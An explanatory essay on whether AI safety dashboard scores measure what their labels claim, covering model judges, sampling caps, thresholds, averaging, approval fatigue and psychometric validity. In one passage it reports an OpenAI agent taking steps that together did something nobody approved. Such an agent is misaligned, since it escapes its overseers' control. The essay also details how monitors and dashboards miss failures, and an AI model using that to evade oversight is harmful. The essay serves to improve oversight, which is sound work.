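# AI Safety Dashboards: Whether Their Scores Measure Safety and How They Affect Human Oversight

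## What does a safety dashboard show, and when is its label true?

An AI safety dashboard is a screen that summarises scores, alerts and status about a running AI system for the people who oversee it. A company might use one for its customer service chatbot, and a hospital might use one for software that reads brain scans. The screen consists of tiles, each of which pairs a label, such as "harmful content", with a number, colour, gauge or trend line. Nobody can read every output of a busy system, so the people in charge often know its behaviour mainly through the tiles, and they depend on each label to describe accurately what its tile measures.

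Control rooms had the same problem long before AI. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators took an indicator light in the control room to mean that the valve was closed. In October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

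The plant had added the light as a safety measure after the valve stuck open a year earlier. The Commission treated the light as one of many sources of confusion, alongside poor training and a failure to pass on warnings from other plants, so the light alone does not explain the accident. But even though the light worked as designed, the operators drew a false conclusion from it because they thought it measured something that its circuit did not measure.

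### Who watches, and what they can decide

An AI system's operator is whoever watches the dashboard and can act on it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes two usual kinds: domain experts, such as a lecturer who checks an AI's marking of student tests, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. In companies the group is wider. Microsoft's *Monitor agent health and performance across your fleet* is a guide for firms that run many AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It lists team managers, administrators who enforce policy, cost managers and security teams as users of the same screens.

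*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

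By this standard, an operator who keeps the dashboard open all day but has no effect on the harm has not overseen the system effectively. The standard is hard to apply because it requires estimating the harm that would have happened without the operator. Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on their framework in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. The exercise helped to show who was responsible for what, but it did not measure whether harm fell.

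The running example comes from radiology, where an AI tool flags possible bleeding in head scans. A radiologist checks individual outputs and overrides the wrong ones. A clinical safety officer watches a performance dashboard for trends across many patients. If the trend looks bad, a committee may restrict the tool to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead may suspend it and report the problem to the vendor. These are all oversight decisions, in which the operator chooses whether to let the system run, look closer, refuse an action, escalate, pause the system or roll it back to an earlier version.

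Faas and colleagues repeat four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: the overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (a tired or drunk overseer lacks it) and the motivation to do the job properly. A dashboard mostly helps with knowledge. It does little for an employee who sees a problem but has no authority to pause the system.

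Many software developers now do an operator's work without the title. *ParallelPilot* (2026) followed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once and monitored them through makeshift arrangements of terminal windows and side panels. Ten of them arranged their sessions so that they could check any one at a glance. Five of those ten did this by splitting their main screen, which made the windows so small that fine detail was easy to miss. Other developers monitor much less. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners reported letting the agent run with little active monitoring, and the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored in real time and talked mostly about reviewing the work afterwards. These findings suggest that designers of dashboards for coding agents cannot count on someone looking at them.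 The findings probably apply poorly to a hospital safety officer, whose job description includes monitoring.

### What is on the screen

Microsoft's Foundry, a platform on which companies build and run AI agents, is a well-documented example. Its overview page shows health scores, alert summaries, the number of active agents, error rates and compliance figures for a whole fleet. An operator who selects one agent sees its active alerts, grouped by severity, and its error rate over time. *Generally Available*, a post by a Microsoft employee (skohlmeier, 2026), describes how operators can attach alert rules to these scores, for example to page the engineer on call when a quality score drops below a set level. Operators can also go from a low score to the trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent did.

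Some dashboard tiles show a severity label. In Microsoft's transparency note on its safety evaluations, a language model rates the content risk of each output as very low, low, medium or high. A language model instructed to grade an AI system's outputs or actions is called a model judge. Other tiles show a defect rate, the share of graded outputs whose score reaches a chosen cut-off. Developers compute this rate on a test set before release. After release, the monitoring system evaluates a sample of live traffic, according to Microsoft's overview of its monitoring tools, so most outputs are never graded.

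Not everything on a safety dashboard concerns safety. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether the service runs consistently, whether it is transparent and of good quality for its users, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and how it affects society. Error rates and completion rates belong mostly to the second category, so an agent that deletes the wrong database without crashing still counts as a completed run. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao and colleagues also conclude that validated methods and common terms for this kind of monitoring are still at an early stage. Each vendor is therefore free to decide what goes into a tile labeled "health".

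A dashboard may also show no alerts because it lacks data on a system, even if that system is failing. In Foundry, agents that aren't connected to the logging service have no health metrics, and operators with different access rights see different lists of agents.

### The approval prompt

The approval prompt is the smallest display that asks for an oversight decision. Before a coding agent runs a command or changes a file, the tool shows the developer the proposed action and waits for a yes or a no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of the company's own coding agent, who see these prompts many times a day and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Usage figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) fit that description. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans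 the agent presents.

The 97% approval rate for commands does not by itself prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. Comparing it with the approval rate for plans is more informative, though a plan also contains more for the developer to disagree with.

An approval prompt resembles a dashboard in that a person looks at a small display and decides whether an AI system may continue, but they differ in three ways. The prompt concerns one action that has not happened yet, while a dashboard mostly summarises many outputs that have already reached users. The prompt halts the agent until someone answers, while an operator can ignore a dashboard for a week. The prompt also displays the command itself rather than a score whose meaning could be in doubt. Results about prompts are therefore evidence about attention and habit, but not about whether the label on a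 dashboard tile is accurate.

### From a label to a number

An engineer could have fixed the indicator light at Three Mile Island by wiring it to a sensor on the valve. The labels on an AI safety dashboard can't be fixed this way, because nobody can observe harmfulness or truthfulness as directly as a valve's position. Researchers call such a property a construct. The score is the number that a classifier, a model judge or another instrument produces to represent the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct on the label, and theories differ on which evidence should count.

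A dashboard tile might read "groundedness: 94%". The term comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot searches a collection of documents and composes an answer from what it finds. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* defines groundedness as how well a response fits the documents supplied to the chatbot, without invented content. A model judge grades each response from 1 to 5, and by default a 3 or higher passes. The tile would then mean that 94% of graded responses passed. That figure depends on which responses were sampled, how the judge graded them, where the cut-off was set and how the results were averaged.

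The 94% on the tile is the share of answers the judge found to be grounded in the documents. An operator in a hurry may well read it as the share that are true, but the two can differ even if the judge never makes a mistake. One of Microsoft's sample exchanges is about a shop that opens from nine to six on weekdays. If the shop has since shortened its hours and nobody has updated the document, a chatbot that repeats the old hours is grounded but wrong. A grounded response can also leave out information the customer needed, and Microsoft has a separate evaluator for completeness.

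The label can mislead if the judge misses invented content, because the score is then a poor measure of groundedness. It can also mislead when the judge is excellent, if the operator wants to know something other than groundedness. Evidence of construct validity addresses the first problem. The second requires better operator training or a more precise label.

Vendors sometimes disclose the limits of their evidence. In its transparency note, Microsoft says that its understanding of sexual, violent and self-harm content is preliminary and less developed than its understanding of hateful and unfair content, so it makes weaker claims about how well its metrics represent those three harms. It also advises customers to keep human reviewers involved. An operator who sees only a defect rate of 1% under each of the four labels cannot tell that the evidence behind them differs.

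### Counting alerts

A threshold is the score at which an output counts as a defect or raises an alert. High scores are bad when the system measures severity of harm, and low scores are bad when it measures groundedness. Any threshold will misclassify some cases, as a table of invented counts can show. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers in a day, the system grades all of them, and careful reviewers would find 20 real failures.

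| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real failures (in this example, 20 of 1,000, or 2%). Sensitivity is the share of real failures that raise an alert (18 of 20, or 90%). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision, also known as positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are real failures (18 of 67, or about 27%). An instrument can therefore catch 90% of real failures even though nearly three in four of its alerts are false, because harmless cases far outnumber failures.

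If the dashboard uses the same threshold for its defect rate, the tile will show 6.7%, more than three times the true failure rate. A stricter threshold would catch more of the 20 failures but also flag more of the 980 harmless answers. The operator sees only the bottom row of the table, which shows 67 answers with alerts and 933 without. To fill in the other rows, someone has to read the answers, including many that raised no alert.

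Automation bias and alarm fatigue can undermine the use of even a good instrument. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated signal, or to assume that no signal means no problem, without weighing other evidence. For example, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that people supervising a coding agent were often highly confident while they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Alarm fatigue is the loss of response to alarms after many false or unimportant ones. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, which would give operators little reason to react to another.

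### A valid score and a helpful display

A tile's score is valid if it measures what the label names. Validity is separate from whether showing the score to operators leads them to better oversight decisions, though the two are easy to confuse. A score can meet either condition without the other.

At Three Mile Island, an accurate temperature reading did not help the operators, who had no clear idea how to respond to it. Procedures required staff to shut a backup valve, the block valve, whenever the temperature in the pipe behind the relief valve exceeded 130°F. By the day of the accident, the temperature had been well above that for weeks, but the block valve was still open. The Commission also found that operators lacked adequate information about what temperatures to expect in that pipe once the relief valve had opened.

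In a more recent case, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. The full command was on the screen, with no score to misread, yet only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the artificial setting is unlikely to fully explain why so few testers refused.

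Conversely, a display can help even though its score is not valid, though the example is somewhat contrived. Suppose a tile labelled "harmful content" uses a classifier that responds mostly to swear words. A politely worded answer that encourages self-harm triggers no alert, so the score is not a valid measure of harmfulness. But suppose also that this chatbot quotes customers' messages back to them, and that customers swear when the document search breaks and they get useless answers. The score then jumps with every breakdown, and an operator who opens the traces behind the jump finds the fault hours earlier than without the tile. This benefit lasts only as long as swearing coincides with broken searches, and an operator who believes the label will still miss the polite harmful answers.

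The light at Three Mile Island may have been useful in the same precarious way. Operators who read the light as "closed" were right whenever the valve responded to the signal. They were wrong only when the valve stuck, which was the situation that had prompted the plant to install the light.

The two questions also call for different studies. To check validity, researchers compare scores with careful independent judgments of the same outputs, which doesn't require operators. To find out whether a display helps, researchers must observe operators making decisions with and without it, on cases where the researchers know the right decision. A vendor whose model judge agrees closely with human raters has evidence that the score is valid, but doesn't yet know what operators will do when they see the tile.

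## How does a model's output become a green or red tile?

Suppose a retailer's chatbot sends 10,000 replies in a day, and a tile labelled "violent content" stays green throughout. The colour depends on choices about what to record, what to grade, where to set the threshold and how to add up the results. The company that sells the monitoring software makes some of these choices, and the retailer makes the rest, sometimes by leaving a default setting unchanged. Each step discards information, which an operator can recover only from the earlier records. Foundry is a convenient example because Microsoft documents most of the steps.

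### Logging

A monitoring system can grade only what reaches its logs. Foundry's dashboard reads from Application Insights, Microsoft's logging service. A customer's engineers decide which systems send records there, and those systems can include agents that run outside Foundry, an option that became generally available in November 2026, according to Microsoft's *Register an agent that runs outside Foundry, find production issues with Insights* (2026).

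The engineers also decide how much of each exchange to record, which limits what anyone can grade later. Microsoft's evaluator for violent content needs only the user's message and the reply. Its evaluator for prohibited actions, still in preview, also needs the agent's tool calls, which are its requests to other software. If the log holds only the text of the conversation, and an agent deletes a customer's order without mentioning it, the judge will have no evidence of the deletion.

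### Sampling

Grading costs money because a language model has to read every graded reply. Foundry customers therefore set the share of replies to grade, and a separate limit caps evaluation runs per hour. According to Microsoft's *Monitor agents with the Agent Monitoring Dashboard*, the default limit is 100 runs, and the system skips any further runs until the next hour. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a similar pair of controls and gives cost as the reason for its cap.

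Capping the number of replies graded each hour gives quiet hours too much weight. Suppose the chatbot sends 2,000 replies in a busy hour, 100 of them defective, and 100 replies in a quiet hour, none defective. The true defect rate over the two hours is 100 in 2,100, or 4.8%. If the system grades 100 replies from each hour, and the busy hour's sample is typical, it finds 5 defects in 200 and reports 2.5%. Weighting each hour by its traffic would correct the figure, but only if someone notices that the system hit the cap.

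Even a random sample can miss failures. Suppose the judge grades 500 of the day's 10,000 replies and finds no defects. The tile would show a defect rate of 0%, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 defective replies that day. At that rate, the chance that 500 random replies contain no defects is (1 − 0.006)^500, or about 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n cases with no defects.

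By default, Foundry grades at most 100 replies an hour. Finding no defects in 100 replies rules out only defect rates above roughly 3%. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the operator needs 3,000 replies with no defects found, which takes thirty hours at that cap. These figures assume that the judge catches every defect. If it catches 90% of them, the upper limit on the defect rate after 500 replies with none found rises from 0.6% to about 0.67%.

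The rule of three applies only to random samples, and one of Foundry's newer options deliberately avoids random sampling. In *Build 2026*, Kohlmeier (2026) announced a preview feature that evaluates a curated sample of live traffic. According to Microsoft's *Convert agent traces into evaluation datasets (preview)*, the software first drops single-character messages and other traffic of little interest. It then uses MinHash, a quick way to estimate how much two texts overlap, to keep near-identical prompts from filling the sample.

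A curated sample is a sensible way to find varied problems on a small budget, but its defect rate doesn't estimate the defect rate in the traffic. If 2,000 customers ask the same question and all get a harmful reply, the sample may contain only a handful of those exchanges. If the failures occur in unusual, one-off conversations, the sample will probably overrepresent them. An operator who reads "2%" on a tile needs to know how the system chose the replies.

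### Grading

A model judge reads each sampled exchange. Microsoft hosts the judge for harmful content and writes the definitions it applies, while the customer chooses which categories to switch on. The judge gives each category a severity score from 0 to 7 and a short written reason. For violence, scores of 0–1 cover violence-related words in an informational context, and 2–3 cover fictional or real events described without graphic detail or glorification. Scores of 4–5 include threats of violence, and 6–7 include the promotion of terrorism.

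The score is much less detailed than the text. A reply that threatens someone and a reply that blames a victim of physical abuse both belong at 4–5, so an operator who sees only "violence: 4" cannot tell them apart. The judge's written reason may preserve the difference, but it is lost when the system turns thousands of scores into a rate. Microsoft warns that the judge may also wrongly rate highly violent content as low or very low, and found that it agreed more closely with human labellers on some categories than on others.

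A judge that grades one reply or action at a time can also miss a failure that spans many of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that took steps that each looked acceptable but together did something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and, before restoring it, added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. Kohlmeier announced a more modest change for Foundry, a preview of evaluators that score entire conversations.

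Foundry applies the same evaluators before release and to live traffic, and skohlmeier argues that a score therefore means the same thing in both settings. That is reasonable for the severity of a single reply, but not for defect rates, because developers often write test prompts to provoke bad answers and most customers don't. A drop in the defect rate from 5% in testing to 1% in production may reflect only the difference in prompts.

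### The threshold

The threshold turns each severity into a pass or a defect. The invented example below shows how much the defect rate depends on the threshold. A judge has graded 1,000 replies, and the last column gives the defect rate if replies in that row's severity band and all higher bands count as defects.

| Severity | Replies | Defect rate with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 940 | not used |
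| 2–3 | 40 | 6% |
| 4–5 | 15 | 2% |
| 6–7 | 5 | 0.5% |

If the tile turns red above 3%, it is red with a threshold of 2 and green with a threshold of 4 or 6, even though the replies and the judge's scores are the same in all three cases.

Foundry's default threshold is 3, and scores up to and including the threshold pass, so it counts scores of 4 and above as defects. Microsoft's guide to evaluation results describes the default in words, as counting content "exceeding" a threshold of "Medium". A reader could easily conclude that medium content passes and only scores of 6–7 count as defects. That reader would take the tile's 2% to be the rate of high-severity replies, which is actually 0.5%.

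Customers can change the threshold, and Microsoft suggests that they consider doing so if their field treats some content as more sensitive. A homework helper for ten-year-olds might count any score of 2 or higher as a defect, but a writing tool for crime novelists would constantly report defects at that setting. Whoever sets the threshold is judging what is acceptable in a particular product, and that person may never watch the dashboard. Microsoft's *Agent observability in Azure Monitor at Ignite 2026* (2026) presents Foundry as the tool for people who build agents and Azure Monitor, the company's general monitoring service, as the tool for IT operators. An operator could easily inherit a threshold that a developer on another team picked months earlier.

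Once the system applies the threshold, replies scored 4 and 7 each count as one defect, and a reply scored 3 is not counted. If the number of worst replies in the table tripled from five to fifteen while the number scored 4–5 fell from fifteen to five, the defect rate would still be 2%.

### The time window

A rate also depends on the period it covers, which the operator can choose in Foundry. A long period dilutes a sudden change. If the defect rate is 1% for six days and 9% on the seventh, with equal numbers of graded replies each day, the weekly rate is 2.1%. A weekly tile with a 3% limit stays green, although the seventh day's rate was three times the limit. Microsoft's dashboard has charts below its summary cards, and a daily chart would show the jump.

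Short windows respond faster but vary more by chance. If the true rate holds steady at 2% and the system grades 100 replies an hour, the rate on an hourly tile would still exceed 3% in about one hour out of seven. Showing the number of graded replies next to the rate would help the operator decide whether a red hour deserves attention.

### Combining several rates

A company that tracks several kinds of harm, or dozens of agents, may want a single figure that covers them all. Foundry's fleet overview, for example, includes health scores, though Microsoft's guide gives no formula for them.

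When one component of a weighted average changes, the average changes by that amount times the component's weight. Suppose an index averages the defect rates for four kinds of harm, all at 1%. If the rate for self-harm content alone rises to 5%, the index rises only to 2%, and with a 3% limit the tile stays green. The effect is stronger across a large fleet. In an average over twenty agents, one agent's defect rate can rise from 1% to 21% and add only one percentage point to the index.

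Averaging severity scores can also hide rare, serious failures. If each reply is scored at the midpoint of its band, the mean severity in the table of 1,000 replies is about 0.67. Moving ten replies from the lowest band to the highest triples the number of high-severity replies from 5 to 15, but raises the mean only to 0.73 on a scale that goes up to 7. Microsoft avoids this problem by reporting defect rates for harmful content and averaging scores only for quality metrics.

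Foundry does offer a score that combines different criteria. In Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)*, the customer lists criteria and gives each a weight, a model judge marks each one from 1 to 5, and the software divides the weighted average by 5, so full marks equal 1. A score of 0.5 or more passes by default. Microsoft's example rubric, for an agent that books restaurant tables, has six criteria with weights that add up to 31. Enforcing the restaurant's rules, such as a maximum party of eight, has a weight of 5. An agent with the lowest mark for enforcing the rules and full marks for everything else would score (26 × 5 + 5 × 1) / (31 × 5), or 0.87, and pass.

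A judge may not grade that way in practice. Microsoft also shows the result for an agent that books a table for twelve. The judge gives this agent low marks for tool use and general quality as well as for the broken rule, and its total of 0.35 fails. The average is therefore most likely to hide a failure that lowers the mark for only one criterion.

Microsoft advises customers to run separate safety evaluators alongside the rubric, so an operator who also looks at those tiles would still see safety failures. But Kohlmeier lists safety among the qualities that a rubric can weigh, together with task success, tone, cost and speed. An agent scored on such a rubric could make up for unsafe replies with good scores on speed and cost.

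A designer could instead give the combined tile the colour of its worst component so that good results elsewhere can't hide a failure, but this produces more false alarms. If ten components each have an independent 5% chance of turning red by accident on a given day, the combined tile will turn red by accident on about 40% of days.

Combining all users into one score also loses information. Schwartz and Waters (2026) object in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that a single safety score rarely comes with an explanation of what it is a percentage of, or which users and conditions it covers. A chatbot with an overall defect rate of 1% might fail in 10% of its replies to the tenth of customers who write in Spanish and never fail for anyone else.

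### The colour

The last step replaces the rate with a colour or a status word. On a tile with a 3% limit, 0% and 2.9% are the same green. Microsoft's guide suggests limits for some metrics. For example, it advises customers to investigate if fewer than 95% of an agent's runs complete successfully. For evaluation scores, it gives no figure and refers readers to the documentation for each evaluator. Customers who want a tile to turn red for violent content have to choose the limit themselves.

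Some colours represent a change in results rather than the level of risk. When a customer compares evaluation runs in Microsoft Foundry, the colours show whether a change from the baseline is statistically significant. The strongest "improved" code requires a p-value of 0.001 or less, meaning a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if nothing had changed. A system could earn that code with 10% of its replies still defective, if the baseline rate was 20%.

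Missing data can also appear on a tile as a zero, which looks like a good result. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice lists a disabled category and an unsupported model as possible causes when every safety metric in an evaluation is zero. Designers therefore need a separate status for "not measured". Operators can sometimes check for themselves. Microsoft says they can click on a tile in one of Foundry's dashboards to open the database query behind it.

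### Sending cases to a person

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents, as the company described it in March 2026, relied on a language model's judgement rather than on a rate crossing a limit. The model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, monitored 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and could read the full conversation, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. It assigned a category and a severity to the behaviour it flagged, and the system sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

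This arrangement can catch failures too rare to turn a tile red. In the invented example, a tile with a 3% limit stays green despite the five worst replies out of 1,000. In a system like OpenAI's, all five would reach a reviewer if the monitor graded them correctly. Sampling error also matters much less when the monitor covers nearly all traffic. But the 0.1% of traffic that OpenAI's monitor did not cover came mainly from custom and local setups, so it could have entirely missed a problem specific to those setups.

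OpenAI still had to decide which cases were serious enough for a person to read, but this cut-off affects how much reviewers have to read rather than the colour of a tile. With the invented numbers, they would read five cases per 1,000 if they started at severity 6, and sixty if they started at severity 2. It is also hard to tell from individual cases whether failures are becoming more common, so rates are still useful to a company that reviews cases.

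By October 2026 OpenAI had a longer process. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists its layers in order: activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Automated layers can spare people from reading many harmless cases, but any layer that can dismiss a case can also dismiss a real failure before a person sees it.

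## What evidence would show that a safety score measures what its label says?

One tile on the retailer's dashboard, labeled "harmful content rate", shows 2%. Even with random sampling and a sensible threshold, the judge's scores may reflect something other than harmfulness, such as profanity. Psychologists have faced the same doubt for decades, because they too measure constructs, such as anxiety or intelligence. Much of the theory researchers now apply to safety scores comes from psychological testing.

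### Without an answer key

The simplest way to check a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, an accepted independent measure of what the tester cares about. For example, an employer can compare applicants' scores on a block puzzle with their later output in the factory. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests for which no available criterion is good enough.

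Human ratings of harmful content are not necessarily more accurate than a model judge's scores. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a similar case, in which a psychologist checks a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The rating, like the test, rests on a small sample of the patient's behaviour, so the psychologist has no reason to trust it more unless someone has already shown that the psychiatrist's methods are better. Similarly, a rater who spends twenty seconds on a reply about drug doses may miss a dangerous error that the model judge catches. If the judge and the raters agree, they are probably responding to something in common, but it may not be harmfulness.

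Cronbach and Meehl proposed looking for a pattern of evidence instead. They used the term nomological network for the laws, often rough and statistical, that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable things. For the harmful content tile, such a network might yield these predictions. Replies to prompts that testers wrote to provoke harm should score higher on average than replies about delivery times. Scores should rise if engineers remove the chatbot's safety instructions, but not if they only make its tone curter. Replies with high scores should draw more customer complaints.

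Scores can also fit a prediction too closely. A scale of attitudes toward the church should give different scores to church members and people who never attend, but if the scores matched attendance almost perfectly, that would suggest the scale measures attendance. Likewise, if the judge gives a high score to every reply to a provocative prompt, including polite refusals, it is reacting to the prompt rather than the reply.

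*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a check of this kind that exposed a fault in software US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' future costs and used them as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the predictions with patients' health, which the software did not use, and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. Unequal access to care had led to different spending on patients with the same needs. A test of how accurately the software predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

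Failed predictions are harder to interpret. If high-scoring replies draw no extra complaints, the judge may be wrong, or customers may rarely complain about harmful replies. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, warn economists who use AI-generated measures that when the theory is weak, a mismatch may be evidence against the theory. Successful predictions rule out only some rival explanations. Cronbach and Meehl therefore wrote that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated" to be correct, and asked test makers to state a degree of validity instead of declaring a test valid.

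### Harmfulness or rudeness?

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) expressed part of this reasoning as a table of correlations. Measures of the same construct should agree even when their methods differ (convergent evidence), and they should not agree too closely with measures of other constructs (discriminant evidence). Checking for both requires at least two constructs and two methods.

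Suppose that a model judge and a team of trained raters each score the same 1,000 replies for harmfulness and for rudeness. Many harmful replies are also rude, but a reply can have one property without the other, such as a polite reply that encourages self-harm or a sarcastic one about a late parcel. The table below gives invented correlations for a judge called A. A correlation of 1 means that one set of scores rises in a straight line with the other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each method's scores are when it scores the same replies again.

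| Judge A | Judge: harmfulness | Judge: rudeness | Raters: harmfulness | Raters: rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmfulness | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: rudeness | 0.48 | (0.88) | | |
| Raters: harmfulness | 0.72 | 0.35 | (0.85) | |
| Raters: rudeness | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.45 | (0.86) |

The judge's harmfulness scores correlate at 0.72 with the raters' harmfulness scores, well above zero. By Campbell and Fiske's rules, that figure should also exceed 0.36 and 0.35, the correlations between one method's harmfulness scores and the other method's rudeness scores, and it does. It also passes a stricter test by exceeding 0.48 and 0.45, the correlations between harmfulness and rudeness within a single method, which could be high merely because the same judge or the same people produced both scores. The table therefore supports the label. Campbell and Fiske also asked whether constructs relate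 to one another in the same pattern under every method, but checking that takes at least three constructs.

Judge B, tested on the same replies, gives a different picture.

| Judge B | Judge: harmfulness | Judge: rudeness | Raters: harmfulness | Raters: rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmfulness | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: rudeness | 0.84 | (0.88) | | |
| Raters: harmfulness | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.85) | |
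| Raters: rudeness | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 | (0.86) |

Judge B's harmfulness scores correlate at 0.38 with the raters' harmfulness scores but at 0.68 with their rudeness scores. Judge B's own harmfulness and rudeness scores correlate at 0.84, which is almost as high as each score's reliability, so the dashboard would in effect show rudeness twice under different labels. A vendor could still truthfully report that judge B's harmfulness scores are significantly correlated with human ratings, because with 1,000 replies a correlation of 0.38 is far too large to be chance.

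The 0.38 arises mostly because rude replies in the sample are often harmful as well. A partial correlation removes the part of the relationship that the raters' rudeness scores can account for:

(0.38 − 0.68 × 0.45) / √((1 − 0.68²) × (1 − 0.45²)) ≈ 0.11

The same calculation for judge A gives 0.67. Among replies that people find equally rude, judge A's scores still separate the more harmful from the less harmful, while judge B's barely do. If developers responded to a red tile from judge B by making the chatbot more polite, the "harmful content rate" would fall even if the chatbot still gave as much harmful advice.

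Patterns like judge B's were common in the studies that Campbell and Fiske collected. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. One likely cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person affects every rating. A buyer can learn little from a single figure for agreement between a judge and human raters, because it leaves out the comparisons that could provide evidence against the label.

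The methods also need to be different. Two language models with the same grading instructions might both miss harm that is politely worded, and their agreement would then be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach warn of a false sense of security when researchers compare a measure with others that nobody has properly validated. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores would probably match those of other tools that use arrests, even though all these tools miss crimes that lead to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes.

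### Consistent scores can still be wrong

A score can be reliable without being valid. Judges A and B both have a reliability of 0.90 for harmfulness, but only judge A's scores fit the label. A swear-word classifier could be perfectly consistent and still miss every polite harmful reply.

A score still needs some reliability, because one that changes at random cannot follow harmfulness closely. If the errors are purely random, a score's correlation with any other variable cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. The scores from a judge with a reliability of 0.49 could not correlate above 0.70 with even a perfect measure of harmfulness. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher who received 6 out of 100 from a teacher-rating model one year and 96 the next, though it is implausible that anyone's teaching changed that much. A similar swing on a safety dashboard is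 weaker evidence of unreliability, because the chatbot itself may have changed. Engineers can test whether the judge is inconsistent by having it grade the same stored replies again.

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, report that researchers disagree about how to describe the relationship between validity and reliability. Some define validity as the absence of systematic error only, so unreliable scores can be valid if they are right on average. Others also require the absence of random error, which makes reliability necessary for validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model judges, also links systematic error to validity and random error to reliability.

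Random and systematic error are hard to separate in a defect rate, because a threshold can turn random error into systematic error. Suppose the 1,000 severities in the earlier threshold example are the true ones, so that 2% of the replies belong at 4 or above. Suppose also that random errors move a fifth of the 40 replies at 2–3 above the threshold and a fifth of the 15 at 4–5 below it. Eight replies move up and three move down, so the tile shows 2.5%. Grading more replies would not correct this, because more replies lie just below the threshold than just above it.

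### What counts as harmful

All of these checks assume that people agree on what "harmful" means. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that if one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. A school might consider it harmful for a chatbot to give a teenager extreme dieting tips, while a vendor's definition covers only violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm.

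Adcock and Collier, who are political scientists, divide measurement into four levels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply these levels to AI systems. For the tile, they would be:

- **Background concept:** everything that people might mean by harmful content, including meanings that conflict.
- **Systematized concept:** the explicit definition that the company adopts, with the observable features that make a reply count.
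- **Instrument:** the model judge, its instructions, the threshold and the rule for combining scores.
- **Score:** the severity of each reply and the 2% on the tile.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. A team might define it by linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and then count how often each pattern appears. A critic could object that the definition leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational", and detecting the listed patterns more accurately would not fix that. An auditor could instead find a software bug that drops one pattern from the total, which a better definition would not fix. Separating the definition from the software also lets people from the affected groups argue about the definition without having to understand the software.

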